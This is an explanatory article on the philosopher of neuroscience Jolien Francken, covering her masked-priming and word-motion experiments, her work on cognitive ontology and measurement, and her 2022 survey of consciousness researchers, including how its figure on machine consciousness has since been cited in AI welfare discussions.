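# Jolien Francken: from cognitive neuroscience to the philosophy of consciousness science

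## How did Jolien Francken move from brain imaging to philosophy?

Jolien Francken is a Dutch philosopher of neuroscience who trained as a brain researcher. She is an assistant professor at the Swammerdam Institute for Life Sciences, part of the University of Amsterdam's Faculty of Science. She studies what scientists can learn about the mind by measuring the brain, and how much the answer depends on choices they make before scanning anyone. She has written on these questions with the philosophers Marc Slors and Carl Craver, and she led a survey of what consciousness researchers believe about their field.

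### Some basic ideas

A cognitive capacity is something a mind can do, such as remembering a name or stopping an action halfway. Nobody can observe a capacity directly, so experimenters give people a task, such as pressing a button when a certain picture appears, and treat speed and mistakes as evidence about the capacity. Turning a concept into something measurable in this way is called operationalisation. The choice of task matters because recalling a list of words and finding the way through a maze might both pass for tests of memory, but it is an open question whether they test the same thing.

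A neural mechanism is the organised set of brain parts and activities that produces a capacity. Cognitive neuroscientists try to match capacities to mechanisms, and they need tasks to measure the capacities. In a research statement for the University of Amsterdam's Institute for Advanced Study, Francken calls the difficulty of doing this the "measurement problem". Sociologists face it when they decide what counts as religion, and economists face it when they decide what counts as unemployment. Francken thinks cognitive neuroscientists underestimate the problem, although what they can infer from brain data depends on how they defined the capacity in measurable terms.

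The problem is worse in the study of consciousness. Philosophers distinguish phenomenal consciousness, which is what an experience is like for the person having it, from access consciousness, which is information being available for reasoning, report and action. Someone who sees a red flash has an experience of red and can also say "red". An experiment records only what the person says or does, so any conclusion about the experience itself requires an inference.

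### Priming without seeing

Francken has a background in medicine, philosophy and cognitive neuroscience, and earned her doctorate at the Donders Institute, a centre for brain research in Nijmegen. *Peter Hagoort* (Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics, 2025) lists her among the doctoral students of Hagoort, who studies language in the brain. Floris de Lange, another former student of Hagoort's, worked with Francken on most of her early experiments. So did Simon van Gaal, who studies what the brain can do with information a person has not consciously seen.

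Much of that research relies on priming. The experimenter briefly flashes one item, the prime, just before a target, such as a digit, that the participant has to respond to quickly. People answer faster when the prime and target require the same button press than when they require different ones, and the difference in reaction time is the priming effect. The experimenter can hide the prime by showing another image, called a mask, just before or after it. A prime that people cannot report may still speed up or slow down their responses.

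People also adjust to a clash. If the prime and target called for different buttons on one trial, the priming effect shrinks on the next, because the participant has begun to tune out the prime. Van Gaal's *Unconsciously Triggered Conflict Adaptation* provided evidence that this conflict adaptation can happen without awareness of the clash, which many researchers had thought necessary. The 21 participants who were worst at detecting the hidden primes got 50.1% right, about what guessing would give, but their reaction times still showed the adaptation.

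However, whatever hides a prime usually weakens its signal too, so when hidden primes have a smaller effect than seen ones, the cause might be the weaker signal rather than the lack of awareness. Francken, van Gaal and de Lange (2011), in *Immediate and long-term priming effects are independent of prime awareness*, tried to separate the two by keeping the strength of the prime equal and varying the mask. One condition used a metacontrast mask, a shape that fits around the prime's outline without covering it. The other used a pseudomask, which hides the prime much less. Participants could tell the primes apart far better with the pseudomask, but the priming effect was the same in both conditions. So was conflict adaptation, which the researchers used to measure longer-lasting influence. Participants who were good at telling the primes apart also showed no more priming than those who were bad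 at it.

Two psychologists in Brussels, Desender and Van Den Bussche, disagreed with the 2011 paper in a two-page reply, *The magnitude of priming effects is not independent of prime awareness* (2012), whose title reverses the original. Francken, van Gaal and de Lange answered in the same issue of the journal with *Response to Desender & Van den Bussche* (2012), whose subtitle defends "the absence of a relationship between discriminability and priming". The 2011 title had used the word "awareness", but the experiment varied and measured discriminability, meaning how well people can tell one prime from another. Discriminability differs from awareness because a person might guess correctly without having seen anything, or see something and still guess wrong.

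The critics based their next experiment on that gap. In *Disentangling conscious and unconscious processing*, Van den Bussche, Vermeiren and colleagues (2013) showed every prime, the Dutch word for "red" or "blue", for 40 milliseconds between the same masks. After each response, they asked the participant whether the word had been visible. The priming effect was 140 milliseconds when participants were certain of the word and right about it, 48 when they were right but unsure, and 33 when they reported seeing no word. These figures come from 37 of the 56 students tested. The researchers excluded the other 19, mostly because they had too few trials in one of the three categories. The researchers concluded that awareness of a prime makes a large difference to priming, even when signal strength is constant.

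Although their display was identical on every trial, a brain does not respond identically to every 40-millisecond flash. A stronger response could make a word both easier to see and better at priming, in which case the "seen" trials would again be the strong-signal trials. So it remains unclear whether awareness itself adds anything. Priming stayed flat when one team measured awareness by whether participants could tell primes apart, but roughly quadrupled when another team measured it by whether participants reported seeing the word. The tasks also differed, so the measure of awareness may not be the whole explanation.

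The two sides were closer on conflict adaptation. In *Comparing Conscious and Unconscious Conflict Adaptation*, Desender, Van Lierde and Van den Bussche (2013) found that a conflict on the previous trial reduced the priming effect from 109 to 83 milliseconds when the primes were visible, and from 20 to 8 milliseconds when they were hidden. People seem to adapt to a conflict they have not noticed, as van Gaal had argued, though perhaps less than to one they have noticed.

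### Words and moving dots

Francken's doctoral thesis, *Viewing the world through language-tinted glasses* (2016), was on a different topic, the effect of language on perception. Francken set out to find the neural mechanisms through which the two interact. Masks were useful in this research too.

After reading the word "rise", people judge the direction of upward-drifting dots faster than they do after reading "fall". Two models could explain this. On the feedback model, language areas of the brain send signals back to the visual areas and change how those areas process the motion. On the feed-forward model, the word doesn't affect processing in the visual areas, and the brain combines information about the word and the dots only later, at a stage where it represents "up" as a concept. In *Manipulating word awareness dissociates feed-forward from feedback models of language-perception interactions*,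 Francken, Meijs and colleagues (2015) proposed a way to choose between them. Earlier research on monkeys and humans suggested that a mask shown after a stimulus disrupts feedback but leaves the first forward sweep of signals largely intact. If the feedback model is right, masking the word should therefore abolish its effect on how people judge the dots.

Each trial began with a mask for 50 milliseconds, followed by a word for 33. Participants then saw either two more masks, which hid the word, or a blank screen, which left it visible. After a short gap, the dots appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant pressed a button for up or down. The researchers adjusted the difficulty for each person to aim for about 75% correct answers. On one trial in ten, they also asked whether the word had been a motion word, to check how visible it was.

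Thirty-eight people took part. The researchers dropped one for poor performance and four who could identify the masked words better than chance, leaving 33.

| | Reaction time, word and dots agree | Reaction time, word and dots conflict | Errors, agree | Errors, conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible word | 335 ms | 395 ms | 11.3% | 26.9% |
| Masked word | 350 ms | 356 ms | 17.8% | 19.9% |

The masked words still had a small but statistically reliable effect, 6 milliseconds compared with 60 for visible words. Francken and colleagues took this as support for the feed-forward model.

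The masks did not hide the words completely. As a group, the remaining participants still classified 52.8% of the masked words correctly, slightly above chance. When the researchers estimated what would happen at zero visibility, the effect on errors remained, but the effect on reaction times was no longer statistically significant. The argument also assumes that masks block feedback, which this experiment did not test because it involved no brain recordings. Francken and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell why visible words had so much more influence. The reason might be feedback or simply a stronger stimulus, and the 2011 experiment had tried to remove this same confusion of awareness with signal strength.

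In a companion study, *Exploring the automaticity of language-perception interactions*, Francken, Meijs and colleagues (2015) scanned 26 people with MRI to find where in the brain words and motion perception interact. They compared the visual motion areas with the left middle temporal gyrus, a region that other researchers had linked to retrieving word meanings. Only the left middle temporal gyrus was more active when the word matched the dots' motion. An earlier scanner study by Francken, Peter Kok, Hagoort and de Lange had pointed to the same region. Participants in that study could ignore the words, and the behavioural effect was about 20 milliseconds. In the 2015 study, participants had to pay attention to the words, and the behavioural effect was more than three times as large, but the effect on brain activity did not spread to the visual areas.

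The researchers concluded that language and perception interact in "higher-level conceptual areas". That fits the results, but the findings for masked words complicate it. Participants still made 2.8 percentage points more errors when a masked word conflicted with the dots, but the difference in brain activity disappeared, so the scans showed no counterpart to the effect that had made the masked condition interesting. Another complication is that a scan shows only that a region was active. To call that activity conceptual processing, researchers have to rely on earlier studies that tied the region to that capacity, and the people who ran those studies had to choose tasks too.

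### A philosopher among neuroscientists

Francken took up philosophy while still doing experiments. Francken's publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, includes a 2014 paper on how neuroscientists use everyday concepts of the mind, written with Marc Slors, a philosopher of mind at Radboud University in Nijmegen. It appeared two years before Francken's doctorate and a year before the masked-word study. In 2022 Francken, Slors and Carl Craver, an American philosopher known for his account of how scientists explain things by finding mechanisms, published a paper on whether neural mechanisms can settle which capacities the mind has. Francken and Slors published a short Dutch book on consciousness, *Bewustzijn*, in 2023. The collaboration with Craver has continued, and Francken (2025) announced a workshop in Amsterdam that August on mechanistic explanation and scientific progress,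 with Craver among the speakers.

Francken also moved between the two fields in her jobs. Her University of Amsterdam staff profile, *Dr. J.C. (Jolien) Francken*, lists her earlier posts. She was a postdoctoral researcher and senior lecturer in the philosophy of neuroscience at the University of Amsterdam, in the psychology department and the Institute for Interdisciplinary Studies. In those years she belonged to the Conscious Brain Lab, the research group of van Gaal, who became a co-author of the 2022 survey of consciousness researchers. She was also an assistant professor in the Faculty of Philosophy, Theology and Religious Studies at Radboud University. She now works as a philosopher in a life-science institute, where she teaches neurophilosophy, philosophy of science and bioethics to psychobiology students.

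Two recent awards support her work on measurement. In April 2025 Francken won one of four L'Oréal-UNESCO For Women in Science fellowships in the Netherlands. Each winner received €30,000 for five months at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study (NIAS), where researchers from many fields work alongside one another (University of Amsterdam, 2025). Her project there, "Measurement matters" (NIAS, *Jolien Francken*), aims to develop a philosophical toolbox that neuroscientists can use to improve their measurements.

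In 2026 the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) gave Francken one of ten Early Career Partnerships, selected from 61 applications. According to the University of Amsterdam, the award provides €10,000 for an interdisciplinary meeting called "More than numbers". Francken wants to bring together philosophers, ethicists, scientists and organisations that measure things in public life, and ask them what makes a good measurement of things as different as electrical charge, mental disorder and democracy.

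## Can brain data settle what the parts of the mind are?

Psychologists and neuroscientists divide the mind into capacities such as memory, attention, emotion and perception. Philosophers call this kind of classification a cognitive ontology. William James used much the same categories in 1890, and Krickel and Goddu write in *Cognitive Ontology in Terms of Cognitive Homology* that many researchers now want to revise them. Francken, Slors and Craver argue that researchers cannot find the right categories from brain data alone, although brain research seems to offer a way to replace any that are wrong.

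### From everyday words to the laboratory and back

Francken and Slors began by examining what happens when researchers use everyday terms such as "memory" in the laboratory, the subject of their 2014 paper *From Commonsense to Science, and Back*. A researcher narrows the term to something a task can measure, records brain activity during the task, and then reports the finding in everyday terms. The meaning can change at each step. The task may capture only part of what people mean by the word, and someone may then apply a result from a button-pressing task to everything people ordinarily call remembering.

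In 2018 Francken and Slors wrote about the return journey, which they called the "translation problem". They use free will as an example in *De Nieuwe Neurofilosofie* (2019). In the early 1980s the physiologist Benjamin Libet asked people to move a hand whenever they felt like it, and found that the brain began preparing the movement before they were aware of deciding to move. Some people concluded that free will is an illusion. Lieke Asma, a philosopher writing in the same journal issue, thinks Libet did not test the kind of free will that philosophers care about. Many philosophers call an action free if the person does it for good reasons, and an unconscious cause in the brain does not rule that out. More precise recordings would not end this disagreement, because it is about what the recordings are evidence of.

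Francken and Slors conclude that no one group has the final say on concepts like free will or attention. Philosophical analysis starts from everyday use and guides the choice of experimental task, and the results can change how people talk about themselves. Some people with addictions, for instance, now describe themselves as "endorphine-challenged". Francken and Slors want neuroscience, philosophy and everyday language to carry equal weight in negotiating what such words mean, which leaves open what to do when the three disagree.

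### Letting the brain decide

In *Cognitive ontology and the search for neural mechanisms*, Francken, Slors and Craver (2022) criticise what they call the mechanistic anchoring approach, which uses brain data to decide whether two tasks used to study one capacity really measure the same thing. On this approach, the tasks measure one capacity if they engage the same neural mechanism, and researchers should split the capacity in two if they engage different ones.

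There are good reasons for this approach. Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Germany, seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to small, unconscious movements of the questioner. Hans gave the same answers as a person who could calculate, but produced them so differently that it makes sense to speak of different capacities. In memory research, Kathleen McDermott and two co-workers found in 2009 that remembering a list of words and remembering a childhood experience activate partly different brain regions, although researchers use both to test memory.

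One difficulty is that a capacity usually draws on several brain areas, and those areas usually take part in other capacities too, so activity in an area seldom reveals which capacity someone is using. Francken's own scanner studies of language faced this difficulty. Better data might help with it, but the three problems in the 2022 paper would remain even if researchers knew every cause and effect in the brain.

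### Two tasks, one capacity?

The operationalisation problem is how to justify the claim that a task measures the capacity it is meant to measure. Francken and colleagues illustrate it with response inhibition, the capacity to hold back an action a person is about to perform.

In the stop-signal task, a participant presses a key when a stimulus such as a face appears, unless a stop signal follows. The later the signal comes, the more often people fail to stop. Researchers use each person's performance to estimate how long they need to cancel an action, and interpret a shorter time as a sign of better response inhibition. They have adapted the task for monkeys, rats and sheep, and associate poor scores with impulsivity, attention deficit disorder and addictive behaviour.

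In the Simon task, a stimulus appears on one side of a screen, and the correct button is sometimes on the other side. People respond more slowly when the sides don't match. The usual explanation is that they automatically start preparing a response on the side where the stimulus appeared and then have to interrupt it, even though the task has no stop signal.

Researchers use both tasks to measure response inhibition because both seem to involve interrupting an action. However, the interruption is part of what Francken and colleagues call a task model, a set of assumptions about what happens between the stimulus and the response. One could also describe the Simon task as a test of choosing between responses, because it ends with the participant pressing a different button, whereas a successful stop ends with no press.

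Comparing scores does not resolve this. If people who do well on one task also do well on the other, this reassures only someone who already believes the tasks measure the same capacity. Any further behavioural test would be another task, so it would be open to the same doubt.

A drastic solution, based on the operationalism the physicist Percy Bridgman developed in the 1920s, is to define each capacity as whatever its task measures. A task could then never measure the wrong thing, but no two tasks could measure the same thing, and a stop-signal score would have no bearing on whether someone manages to go home after two glasses of wine. Most researchers want to keep that connection with life outside the laboratory, so they ask whether the two tasks engage the same mechanism in the brain.

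### What counts as the same mechanism?

The abstraction problem makes this question difficult, and Francken and colleagues illustrate it with an example from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Lodestones, ceramic magnets and electromagnets all attract iron, so by their behaviour they belong to one kind. But they become magnetic in different ways. Lightning may have magnetised the lodestone, a manufacturer made the ceramic magnet by compacting heated powder in a magnetic field, and the electromagnet needs a current running through a coil. Someone who sorts magnets by how they work could count three kinds. Examining the magnets more closely won't settle whether one or three is the right number, because both descriptions are accurate and one leaves out more detail.

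The same thing happens with brains. Expectations help people make out a noisy image, and there are two main proposals for how. One is that higher brain areas suppress the signals they predicted, so that only the surprising part is passed on. The other is that they sharpen the expected signal, so that it is stronger than competing signals. These are the same mechanism when described loosely, since both use predictions to improve perception, but a more detailed description separates them, and mechanistic anchoring would then require two capacities. Researchers can't count every difference, because no two brains are identical cell for cell and every person would end up with their own set of capacities. They have to decide which differences are relevant, but that depends on which capacity they are trying to explain, and they were studying the mechanisms to find out what the capacities are.

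The boundary problem is how to decide what belongs to a mechanism and what is only background. An electromagnet stops attracting iron when its power source fails, but it is unclear whether the power source is part of the magnet or just something the magnet needs to work. Room temperature also affects how strongly a magnet pulls, and it would be odd to call that a part. In the case of the noisy image, one could include the losing signals in the mechanism that selects the winner, or treat them as the background it selects from. Francken and colleagues think both choices are defensible.

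In practice, neuroscientists draw the boundary by scanning people during a task and again during rest or a control task, then treating the extra activity as relevant to the capacity. With a different control task, different brain areas could show extra activity. So the choice of tasks helps determine what the mechanism is, even though researchers were looking for the mechanism in order to check the tasks.

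Francken and colleagues call this circle the cycle of kinds. Researchers use mechanisms to decide whether tasks measure the same capacity, use their idea of the capacity to decide which mechanisms are the same, and rely on tasks to learn about the capacity.

### Is the circle vicious?

Francken and colleagues argue that the cycle of kinds, though circular, need not end by assuming what it was supposed to establish, because researchers don't have to return to the task they started from. They can use a new task to correct their picture of the mechanism, use the mechanism to refine the capacity, and then improve the tasks again. Francken and colleagues recommend adding a stage to every study in which researchers, after interpreting the data, check whether their categories and task model need correcting.

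Francken and colleagues return to the example of the noisy image. Some experiments had favoured suppression and others sharpening. In 2012, Peter Kok, Floris de Lange and others ran a new experiment in which sounds led people to expect particular striped patterns, and the results favoured sharpening. Francken and colleagues say that this settled the abstraction problem for now, which seems to overstate the result. The experiment was evidence about which mechanism the brain uses, but the abstraction problem was whether the two mechanisms differ enough to be different kinds. Francken and colleagues also note that suppression may still turn up under other conditions.

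The comparison with temperature is more persuasive. The philosopher Hasok Chang has described how scientists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries developed the concept of temperature together with the instruments for measuring it, without a secure foundation for either. They began with how hot things felt, a rough guide that they later corrected with their instruments. Francken and colleagues think that the ordinary experience of remembering can play the same part in the science of memory.

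The history of temperature shows that a circular start can lead to good science, but not that it will in cognitive neuroscience. Francken and colleagues raise the possibility in a footnote that tasks, capacities and mechanisms might come to fit one another well and still be a worse set of categories than one nobody has thought of. They also leave open whether a science can have more than one such stable arrangement.

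### Realists and mechanists

The philosopher Muhammad Ali Khalidi thinks some ways of dividing up the mind are correct because they match causes and effects in the world. His *Cognitive Kinds* (2023) describes kinds as "nodes in causal networks", meaning properties that are systematically connected, as causes or effects, with other properties. On this view, response inhibition is a real kind if it has its own place in such a network. Human interests affect which part of the network scientists study but generally don't change the network.

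Khalidi holds that a psychological category can be valid without matching any structure, mechanism or process in the brain, so he is not defending mechanistic anchoring. He and Francken agree that brain data alone do not settle what the parts of the mind are, but they disagree about whether there is a correct classification to find.

Francken answers Khalidi in *How to build a cognitive ontology*, a later paper that proposes classifying tasks before deciding which capacities they measure. She objects that realism takes too strong a stance on how mind and brain are related, and that anyone who looks for the correct criteria in the brain will run into the abstraction and boundary problems. She also objects that a single correct set of criteria is incompatible with pluralism, the view that different purposes may call for different classifications. The second objection has little force against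 Khalidi, who does not expect to find the criteria in the brain. The appeal to pluralism assumes the point in dispute. A better reply might be that scientists can discover Khalidi's networks only by using tasks, so even a realist has to go through the cycle.

Francken's position also seems to have become stronger. In 2022 she and her co-authors wrote that legitimate kinds have to respect the causal structure of the world, although more than one classification can do so. Khalidi could accept much of that. In the later paper Francken describes her approach as denying that cognition has a nature with "definite joints", which is in tension with her wish to stay neutral about metaphysics. The three problems don't establish this stronger claim. At most they show that researchers cannot identify the joints from brain data, even though the joints might still exist.

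In 2024, Beate Krickel, a philosopher in Berlin, reached a conclusion close to Francken's through what Krickel calls the "triviality problem". Philosophers who explain the mind through mechanisms identify a mechanism partly by what it does. This makes it too easy to find a mechanism for a capacity, because something in people must produce anything they can do, however arbitrarily someone has defined it. Gessell (2021), in *The Legend of Hermann the Cognitive Neuroscientist*, makes a similar point with a fable. Hermann takes Immanuel Kant's eighteenth-century classification of judgements, scans people while they perform the matching tasks, and finds regular patterns of activity. He uses them to map the "Kantian cortex", but the map is not evidence for Kant's categories, because Hermann assumed them when he chose the tasks.

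Krickel agrees with Francken that mechanisms alone cannot yield a meaningful cognitive ontology, but gives them a larger role in discovering one. Krickel thinks they are a good indirect guide to whichever classification organises the evidence best. Francken still counts brain data as one of several criteria whose weight depends on the purpose of the research.

Krickel and the cognitive scientist Mariel Goddu have since proposed a different use for mechanisms. Biologists count a human arm and a bat's wing as the same body part despite their different functions. According to one recent account, this is because the same developmental mechanism produces both. Krickel and Goddu want to sort cognitive capacities in the same way. To find out whether human grammar and the patterning of birdsong are one capacity, researchers would compare how each develops, including the role of learning. The relevant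 mechanism is the one that the capacity needs in order to develop and for which the animal has no backup.

That requirement helps with the boundary problem, because it gives a reason to include some causes and leave out others. It helps less with the abstraction problem. Researchers would still have to decide how similar the development of speech and of birdsong must be to count as the same, and they would have to describe both capacities before they could start looking.

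### Are language and memory separate?

Psychologists have mostly studied language and memory separately, although speaking requires retrieving words from memory. Francken discussed how the two are related with the language researcher Vitoria Piai and the memory researcher Christopher Madan at a workshop in Italy in January 2024. In *Language and/or memory*, Piai, Madan and Francken (2025) narrow the question to two capacities, retrieving words and retrieving episodic memories (memories of particular occasions).

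Some of the evidence links the two. Three people with severe amnesia after damage to the hippocampus, a region important for memory, named fewer pictures correctly than ten healthy people did, although standard tests had found no language problems. And people with primary progressive aphasia, a disease that mainly affects language, do worse than healthy people on tests of episodic memory, even when the tests use pictures instead of words. But some patients have lost one ability and kept the other.

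Piai's own research concerns the brain's electrical rhythms. Someone who hears "The farmer milked a" can retrieve the word "cow" before a picture of a cow appears. As they do, rhythms between about 8 and 25 cycles per second weaken in parts of the temporal and frontal lobes, and slower rhythms strengthen deeper in the temporal lobe. Much the same changes occur when people recognise a word from earlier in an experiment. Piai and colleagues write that, put strongly, the brain uses the same "neuronal infrastructure" for both kinds of retrieval.

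They then use the 2022 argument to criticise their own claim. The abstraction problem arises because two tasks can activate the same area in a scanner but produce different electrical responses there, so whether they share a mechanism depends on the level at which one looks. The boundary problem arises because the weakening of rhythms before the picture appears might be part of word retrieval or might only prepare the brain for it. The operationalisation problem arises because they define episodic retrieval as producing something from memory, but the electrical evidence comes from a test in which people only judge whether a word is old or new. Recognising a word may not require the same capacity as recalling it.

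Even if the rhythms are the same, it is unclear how language and memory are related. Language might be a kind of memory, depend on memory, influence it, or only share some brain processes with it. Piai and colleagues found that the similar rhythms were compatible with most or all of these relationships, and concluded that this similarity does not justify calling language and memory a single domain.

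The workshop audience also disagreed about the level of detail at which to compare the brain processes. Eighty-nine people took part in an informal poll, though not all answered every question. Most of those who answered rejected both overlapping brain activity and joint impairment after brain damage as good criteria for treating the two kinds of retrieval as one domain, although researchers often rely on this evidence. Piai and colleagues recommend that researchers decide which relationship they want to test before they design the experiment. This does not require the field to agree on a single definition of language or memory. For example, once researchers have agreed on a naming test, they can study patients to learn whether damage to the hippocampus makes it harder to name pictures, but the question of whether language and memory are "the same" is not yet clear enough for any experiment.

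## What did Francken's survey of consciousness researchers find?

Researchers who use the word "consciousness" may not all be studying the same thing. To find out how far they agree, Francken, Beerendonk and colleagues asked people who had attended the field's main conference 22 questions, and published the results in *An academic survey on theoretical foundations, common assumptions and the current state* (2022). The seven authors include Simon van Gaal, who had worked on Francken's priming experiments, and the British neuroscientist Anil Seth.

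### Who answered

The researchers ran the survey around two annual meetings of the Association for the Scientific Study of Consciousness (ASSC), in Krakow in 2018 and in London, Ontario, in 2019. They advertised it on social media, on flyers and on slides in conference talks. They received 307 responses and excluded 99 from people who had attended neither meeting, 13 from people who said they had filled in the survey before, and 29 from people who did not say that they studied consciousness. That left 166 responses, about three-quarters of them from 2018. Graduate students made up 39% of the remaining respondents, postdoctoral researchers 19% and faculty 28%. Most worked in neuroscience, psychology or philosophy.

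Most questions offered five answers, from "definitely yes" (scored 1) to "definitely not" (scored 5). Francken and colleagues called a result a consensus only when more than 75% of respondents leaned the same way. Only one of the eleven general questions about consciousness met that standard. It was about Mary, a scientist in a thought experiment who knows everything about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white basement. Almost 90% thought Mary would learn something new when she came out and saw colour.

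### Could a machine be conscious?

Another general question has since attracted much more attention. *Understanding the moral status of digital minds*, a guide by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, quotes its wording as "At present or in the future, could machines (e.g. robots) have consciousness?" Of the respondents, 67.1% answered "definitely yes" or "probably yes", short of the 75% threshold.

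Most of that majority was tentative. The average score was 2.29, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Given that 67.1% said yes, those two numbers are possible only if 15% to 20% of respondents chose "definitely yes" and about half chose "probably yes". No more than about one in six said no, and the rest were neutral.

Because the question uses the word "could", someone who thinks a conscious machine is possible but expects that nobody will ever build one should answer yes. Francken and colleagues drop this distinction when they write that two-thirds of respondents believe this "is or will be the case". The question also combines the present with the future, so the answers don't show how many respondents thought any machine was conscious in 2018.

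It is also unclear what respondents meant by consciousness. Someone thinking of access consciousness could say yes without supposing that the machine experiences anything, whereas saying yes to phenomenal consciousness would be a much bigger claim.

Respondents who thought machines could be conscious were somewhat more likely to think that science could give a complete biophysical explanation of consciousness. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so many people must have held one view without the other. Belief in machine consciousness was not significantly linked to belief in an explanatory gap, the idea that something about consciousness would remain unexplained even after scientists had explained everything it does. About two-thirds of respondents thought machines could be conscious and about two-thirds believed in the gap, so at least a third must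 have held both views.

Those two answers are compatible. A person could believe that explaining what a brain does doesn't explain why there is any experience, and also that a machine doing the same things would have experience. 80,000 Hours points out that even some forms of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, allow for conscious machines.

### How far can one trust the 67%?

If the 166 respondents had been a random sample of consciousness researchers, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points (1.96 × √(0.671 × 0.329 ÷ 166)), so the true figure would probably lie between 60% and 74%.

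However, the margin-of-error formula assumes a random sample, and these people chose to attend the conference and fill in a questionnaire. About 37% of those who attended in 2018 responded. If two-thirds of the respondents said yes, that is only a quarter of the attendees, and nobody knows what the 63% who didn't respond thought. People with strong views about machines may have been more willing to answer, or less willing. A larger sample recruited in the same way would have a smaller margin of error, but it would still be self-selected.

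Francken and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was self-selected and that they did not establish that it represents the field. They compared it with the consciousness researchers who had answered without attending either conference. Across 54 questions, the average answers of the two groups correlated at 0.92 or higher. This offers limited reassurance because the questions include easy ones, such as whether other people are conscious. Two groups that agree on the easy questions will show a high correlation even if they differ by several points on a hard one. The comparison group had also volunteered.

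### Disagreement about the basics

A small majority of respondents (60.6%) thought that people experience more than they have cognitive access to. For example, someone who glances at a grid of letters may feel that they saw all of them but be able to name only a few. Researchers disagree about whether that person experienced the whole grid or only thinks they did. This is close to a disagreement about what consciousness is, and Francken and colleagues regard it as one of the most important in the field.

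Responses to the question about the explanatory gap were similarly split, with 67.5% saying that something would be left out. The researchers warn that their wording was ambiguous. They meant to ask whether there is a "hard problem" of explaining experience, but respondents might have thought the question was about whether the material a mind is made of matters, or whether consciousness has any function at all. Almost the same share, 67.3%, thought a complete biophysical explanation was possible. Again, at least a third of respondents must have given both answers. They may have thought that biology includes more than functions and behaviour, or they may not have noticed the tension.

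Some inconsistency is to be expected in such a mixed group. Francken and colleagues suggest that some neuroscientists may not have known the philosophers' thought experiments, and some philosophers may not have known the brain measures. The survey did not ask respondents whether they thought the mind was physical, though their views on this might have explained many of their other answers. It also did not ask them to write their own definition of consciousness, because the researchers expected that many people would find this difficult and that the replies would be hard to analyse.

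### Which theories looked promising?

Respondents also rated ten theories of consciousness. These four had the highest shares of people calling them promising:

| Theory | Main idea | Rated promising by |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive processing | The brain constantly predicts its sensory input, and people perceive its best guess | 61.3% |
| Global workspace | Information becomes conscious when the brain makes it available to many of its systems at once | 58.0% |
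| Higher-order | A perception becomes conscious when the brain also represents itself as having it | 53.8% |
| Integrated information | Consciousness depends on how far the parts of a system work on one another as a single whole | 44.9% |

Respondents could approve of as many theories as they liked, and about 61% rated between three and nine as promising, so these figures don't show how many people believed each theory. The survey also did not define "promising", which may explain why predictive processing came first. That result was surprising because in 2018 predictive processing was mainly a theory of perception, and hardly anyone had developed it into a theory of consciousness. Francken and colleagues suspect that it did well because it was new and researchers had not yet tested it as hard as the older theories.

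The theories fell into three clusters, and people who liked one theory in a cluster tended to like the others in it. The first cluster contained global workspace theory, higher-order theories, and a lesser-known theory based on attention. The second contained predictive processing, along with one theory that stresses action and another that denies that consciousness happens at a single place or moment. The third contained integrated information theory, local recurrency theory (which ties consciousness to feedback within the brain's sensory areas), a theory of many small "microconsciousnesses", and quantum theories.

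Theories in the same cluster don't necessarily make similar claims, since theories can appeal to the same people for other reasons. The global workspace and higher-order theories, which had the strongest link of all, plausibly do make similar claims. This is less plausible for the third cluster, because more than half of respondents rated quantum theories as not promising, while integrated information theory had many supporters.

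The definitions people accepted are more informative. Supporters of integrated information theory tended to believe in experience beyond cognitive access, while supporters of the global workspace and higher-order theories tended to reject it. These correlations were modest, about 0.24 to 0.30 in size, but they fit Francken's general argument that researchers choose what to measure before they have data. Researchers who define consciousness differently can run good experiments without testing each other's claims. Francken and colleagues think this may be happening in the long dispute over whether consciousness depends on the front or the back of the brain.

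### How to tell whether someone is conscious of something

Respondents agreed more about measurement. When they ranked the best ways to find out whether a person consciously perceived something, 97 put asking the person in their top three, and 48 put it first. Measures that rely on people's own reports received 263 rankings, while other measures, such as brain recordings or tests in which people have to guess between options, received 151. In the dispute over hidden primes, the Brussels psychologists had relied on reports, and Francken had relied on a test of the other kind.

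Almost 65% of respondents thought that progress depended on separating consciousness itself from what leads up to it or follows from it, but the measure they liked best, reports, makes this harder. Many researchers look for the neural correlates of consciousness, the brain processes that go with conscious rather than unconscious perception. They compare brain activity when people say they saw something with activity when they say they did not. But reporting also takes brain activity, which might show up in the comparison without being part of the experience.

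More than 75% of respondents thought that nine of the 17 mental functions listed in the survey, including understanding meaning and response inhibition, could happen without consciousness. They were divided about working memory, thinking and metacognition (knowledge of one's own mental states).

Respondents also judged which creatures are conscious. For fish, 61.5% answered yes, compared with 26.2% for worms, the sharpest drop on the list. The researchers note that this drop may be partly an artefact, because the list did not include insects. In a 2020 poll of philosophers, flies came between fish and worms, at 34.5%. In Francken's survey, 79.9% answered yes for babies, fewer than for monkeys, dogs and octopuses. In *A survey of views about infant consciousness* (2026), 72% of ASSC respondents thought newborns were typically conscious, and 18% were agnostic.

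A larger share of respondents answered yes for machines than for fish, but the machine question covered anything that people might one day build, while the fish question was about existing animals. The result therefore doesn't mean that respondents thought a robot more likely to be conscious than a trout.

### What happened to the 67% figure

The last answers came in August 2019, more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. In 2022 the Google engineer Blake Lemoine became convinced that a language model was sentient after it produced sentences such as "I am, in fact, a person". A system trained on human writing can produce such sentences whether or not it experiences anything, so asking it about its experience, the kind of measure respondents favoured, is little help. Respondents who pictured a robot in 2018 may not have considered this problem. Experience with chatbots could have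 made them more open to machine consciousness or more sceptical of it.

Even so, the figure is now regularly cited in arguments for taking conscious AI seriously. 80,000 Hours cites it alongside the 2020 poll of philosophers and concludes that such results make it "very difficult to rule out the possibility of conscious AI systems". This use is fairly careful because it treats the survey as a sign that the question is open. Francken and colleagues are more cautious still, writing that their results "will not play any evidential role in the science of consciousness".

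Later citations of the figure often omit these details. Transformer's *It's time to take AI welfare seriously* (2024), a news article about a report on the moral status of AI systems, attributes it to "members" of the ASSC and gives no date. A reader in 2024 could easily have assumed that the experts had recent chatbots in mind.

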